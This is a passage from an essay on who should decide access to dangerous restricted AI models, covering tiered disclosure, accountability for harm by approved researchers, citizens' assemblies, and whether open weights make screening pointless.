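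A board could rebut that presumption by giving different people different amounts of detail:

| Who | What they learn |
|---|---|
| The public | Numbers of approvals and refusals, by type of applicant and general reason |
| The applicant | The general reason, and what she could change unless that would be dangerous |
| An independent reviewer with security clearance | The full evidence |

British courts do something similar in some national security cases. A "special advocate", a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person it concerns, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. This is much worse than an ordinary hearing, because the person can't correct mistakes, such as evidence about someone else with the same name, but it is better than having nobody check the evidence. Secrecy should also expire, for example once developers have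 fixed the flaw.

### Who answers when an approved researcher does harm?

Sharing a decision can leave nobody responsible for it. Suppose a board recommends a researcher, the developer gives him access, and he uses the model to shut down a water company. The board can say it only gave advice, the developer can say it followed that advice, and his university can say he passed every check.

Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into standards, information about whether people met them, and the power to punish those who didn't. In this case, each party should answer for what it controlled. The researcher answers for the attack, the university for checking who he was, the developer for monitoring his account, and the board for following its own procedure. Board members shouldn't have to pay damages personally, or few people would serve, but a public inquiry should be able to recommend removing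 them.

None of this compensates the water company's customers. The developer probably has the most money, but Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an institution just because it could afford to carry it out. An insurance pool could pay the victims first and work out who was at fault later. American nuclear operators already share liability for accidents through a pool under the Price-Anderson Act. But insurance can't undo a catastrophe, so it is no reason to approve an applicant who failed a security check.

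### Elected governments and citizens' assemblies

An elected government has a clear claim to the right to decide because people voted for it and can vote it out, which isn't true of any review board. A legislature doesn't have to deliberate perfectly to have this right. Most people would accept that Congress had the right to pass the American health reform of 2010, even though it came out of lobbying and party bargaining.

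The claim to public consent gets weaker as decisions move further from voters. Buchanan and Keohane note that officials have so much discretion that the public's influence can become nominal. Americans elected a president, who appointed a commerce secretary, whose department approved more than 100 organisations without publishing its criteria. A law that set the criteria and let courts hear appeals would have a much better claim.

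*Who decides who goes first?*, an article about rationing healthcare, argues that decision-makers should be chosen for how well they can meet the requirements of a fair and legitimate decision. By that standard, elected officials can't justify a secret list of approved researchers just by having won an election.

A citizens' assembly gets its authority from its members, who are ordinary people chosen by lottery, usually with adjustments for age, sex and region. Organisers pay experts to brief them before they discuss a question and vote. Ireland set one up in 2016 with 99 citizens and a chair. It recommended allowing abortion, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

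Most members of an assembly have no career in AI to protect, and a company can't lobby them before the draw. But a small assembly can miss small groups. In a simple lottery for 100 places, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has about a 37 per cent chance of getting no members (0.99¹⁰⁰). Organisers also have a lot of influence because they choose the experts and the question.

An assembly could answer questions that depend on values rather than knowledge of virology, such as whether a 5 per cent yearly chance of a serious incident is acceptable, or whether critics of a developer should have reserved places. A legislature could then put the answers into law, as Ireland's parliament did after the referendum. An assembly couldn't judge 600 applications or keep classified evidence safe, and its authority would end at the border, since people in other countries wouldn't be in the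 draw.

### Should anyone have this power?

Developers could avoid choosing who gets access by publishing the model's weights. Nobody would need to apply, and there would be no board to capture and no secret list. An Iranian student, an independent biologist and a critic whose last paper embarrassed the company would all get the same model as Microsoft.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, has encouraged cooperation, lowered costs and weakened monopolies for three decades. Seger and colleagues accept that publishing AI models has mostly done more good than harm so far, and that it allows outside oversight and spreads control beyond a few companies. The history of gatekeepers in this field gives people reason to find those benefits attractive.

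They still conclude that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Developers can often fix flaws in ordinary software quickly. Flaws in AI models take longer to study and are harder to fix, and an attacker can keep using the old version. A company that publishes a model also decides for everybody, including people who would have refused the risk, so publishing doesn't avoid the question of who has the right to decide.

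Supporters of openness have a stronger argument when a similar model is already public. The best models with downloadable weights trail the best restricted ones by only months. Solicitors Journal compares this with the 1990s, when the American government tried to stop the export of strong encryption. The controls failed because the software was freely available around the world. The journal says AI differs because developers can control access to models on their own servers, and because the largest models need a data centre to run. But it adds that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen keep improving and often need less hardware.

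If open models trail restricted ones by six months, refusing a malicious applicant delays him by six months at most. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, as the Glasswing partners did. It is worth much less against a biological weapon, because nobody can immunize a whole population in six months. If a model would be catastrophic in the wrong hands, screening researchers isn't enough, and governments would also have to stop others from publishing equally capable weights.

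The lag also limits what an approved researcher gains. If a board takes six weeks to answer, the virologist has about four and a half months to use the restricted model for her vaccine work before she could download a similar one. If the board takes six months, she would have little reason to apply.

Research on a particular company's model requires access to that model, even when open models are available. Six months later, the developer can still keep a researcher out, but has less of a security reason to do so.

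Restrictions justified by danger should therefore end when anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability. Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit supports the same conclusion, since a gatekeeper that no longer prevents any harm has lost its main justification. The developer could still charge for computing and protect its weights from theft, but it could no longer cite danger as a reason to turn a researcher away.
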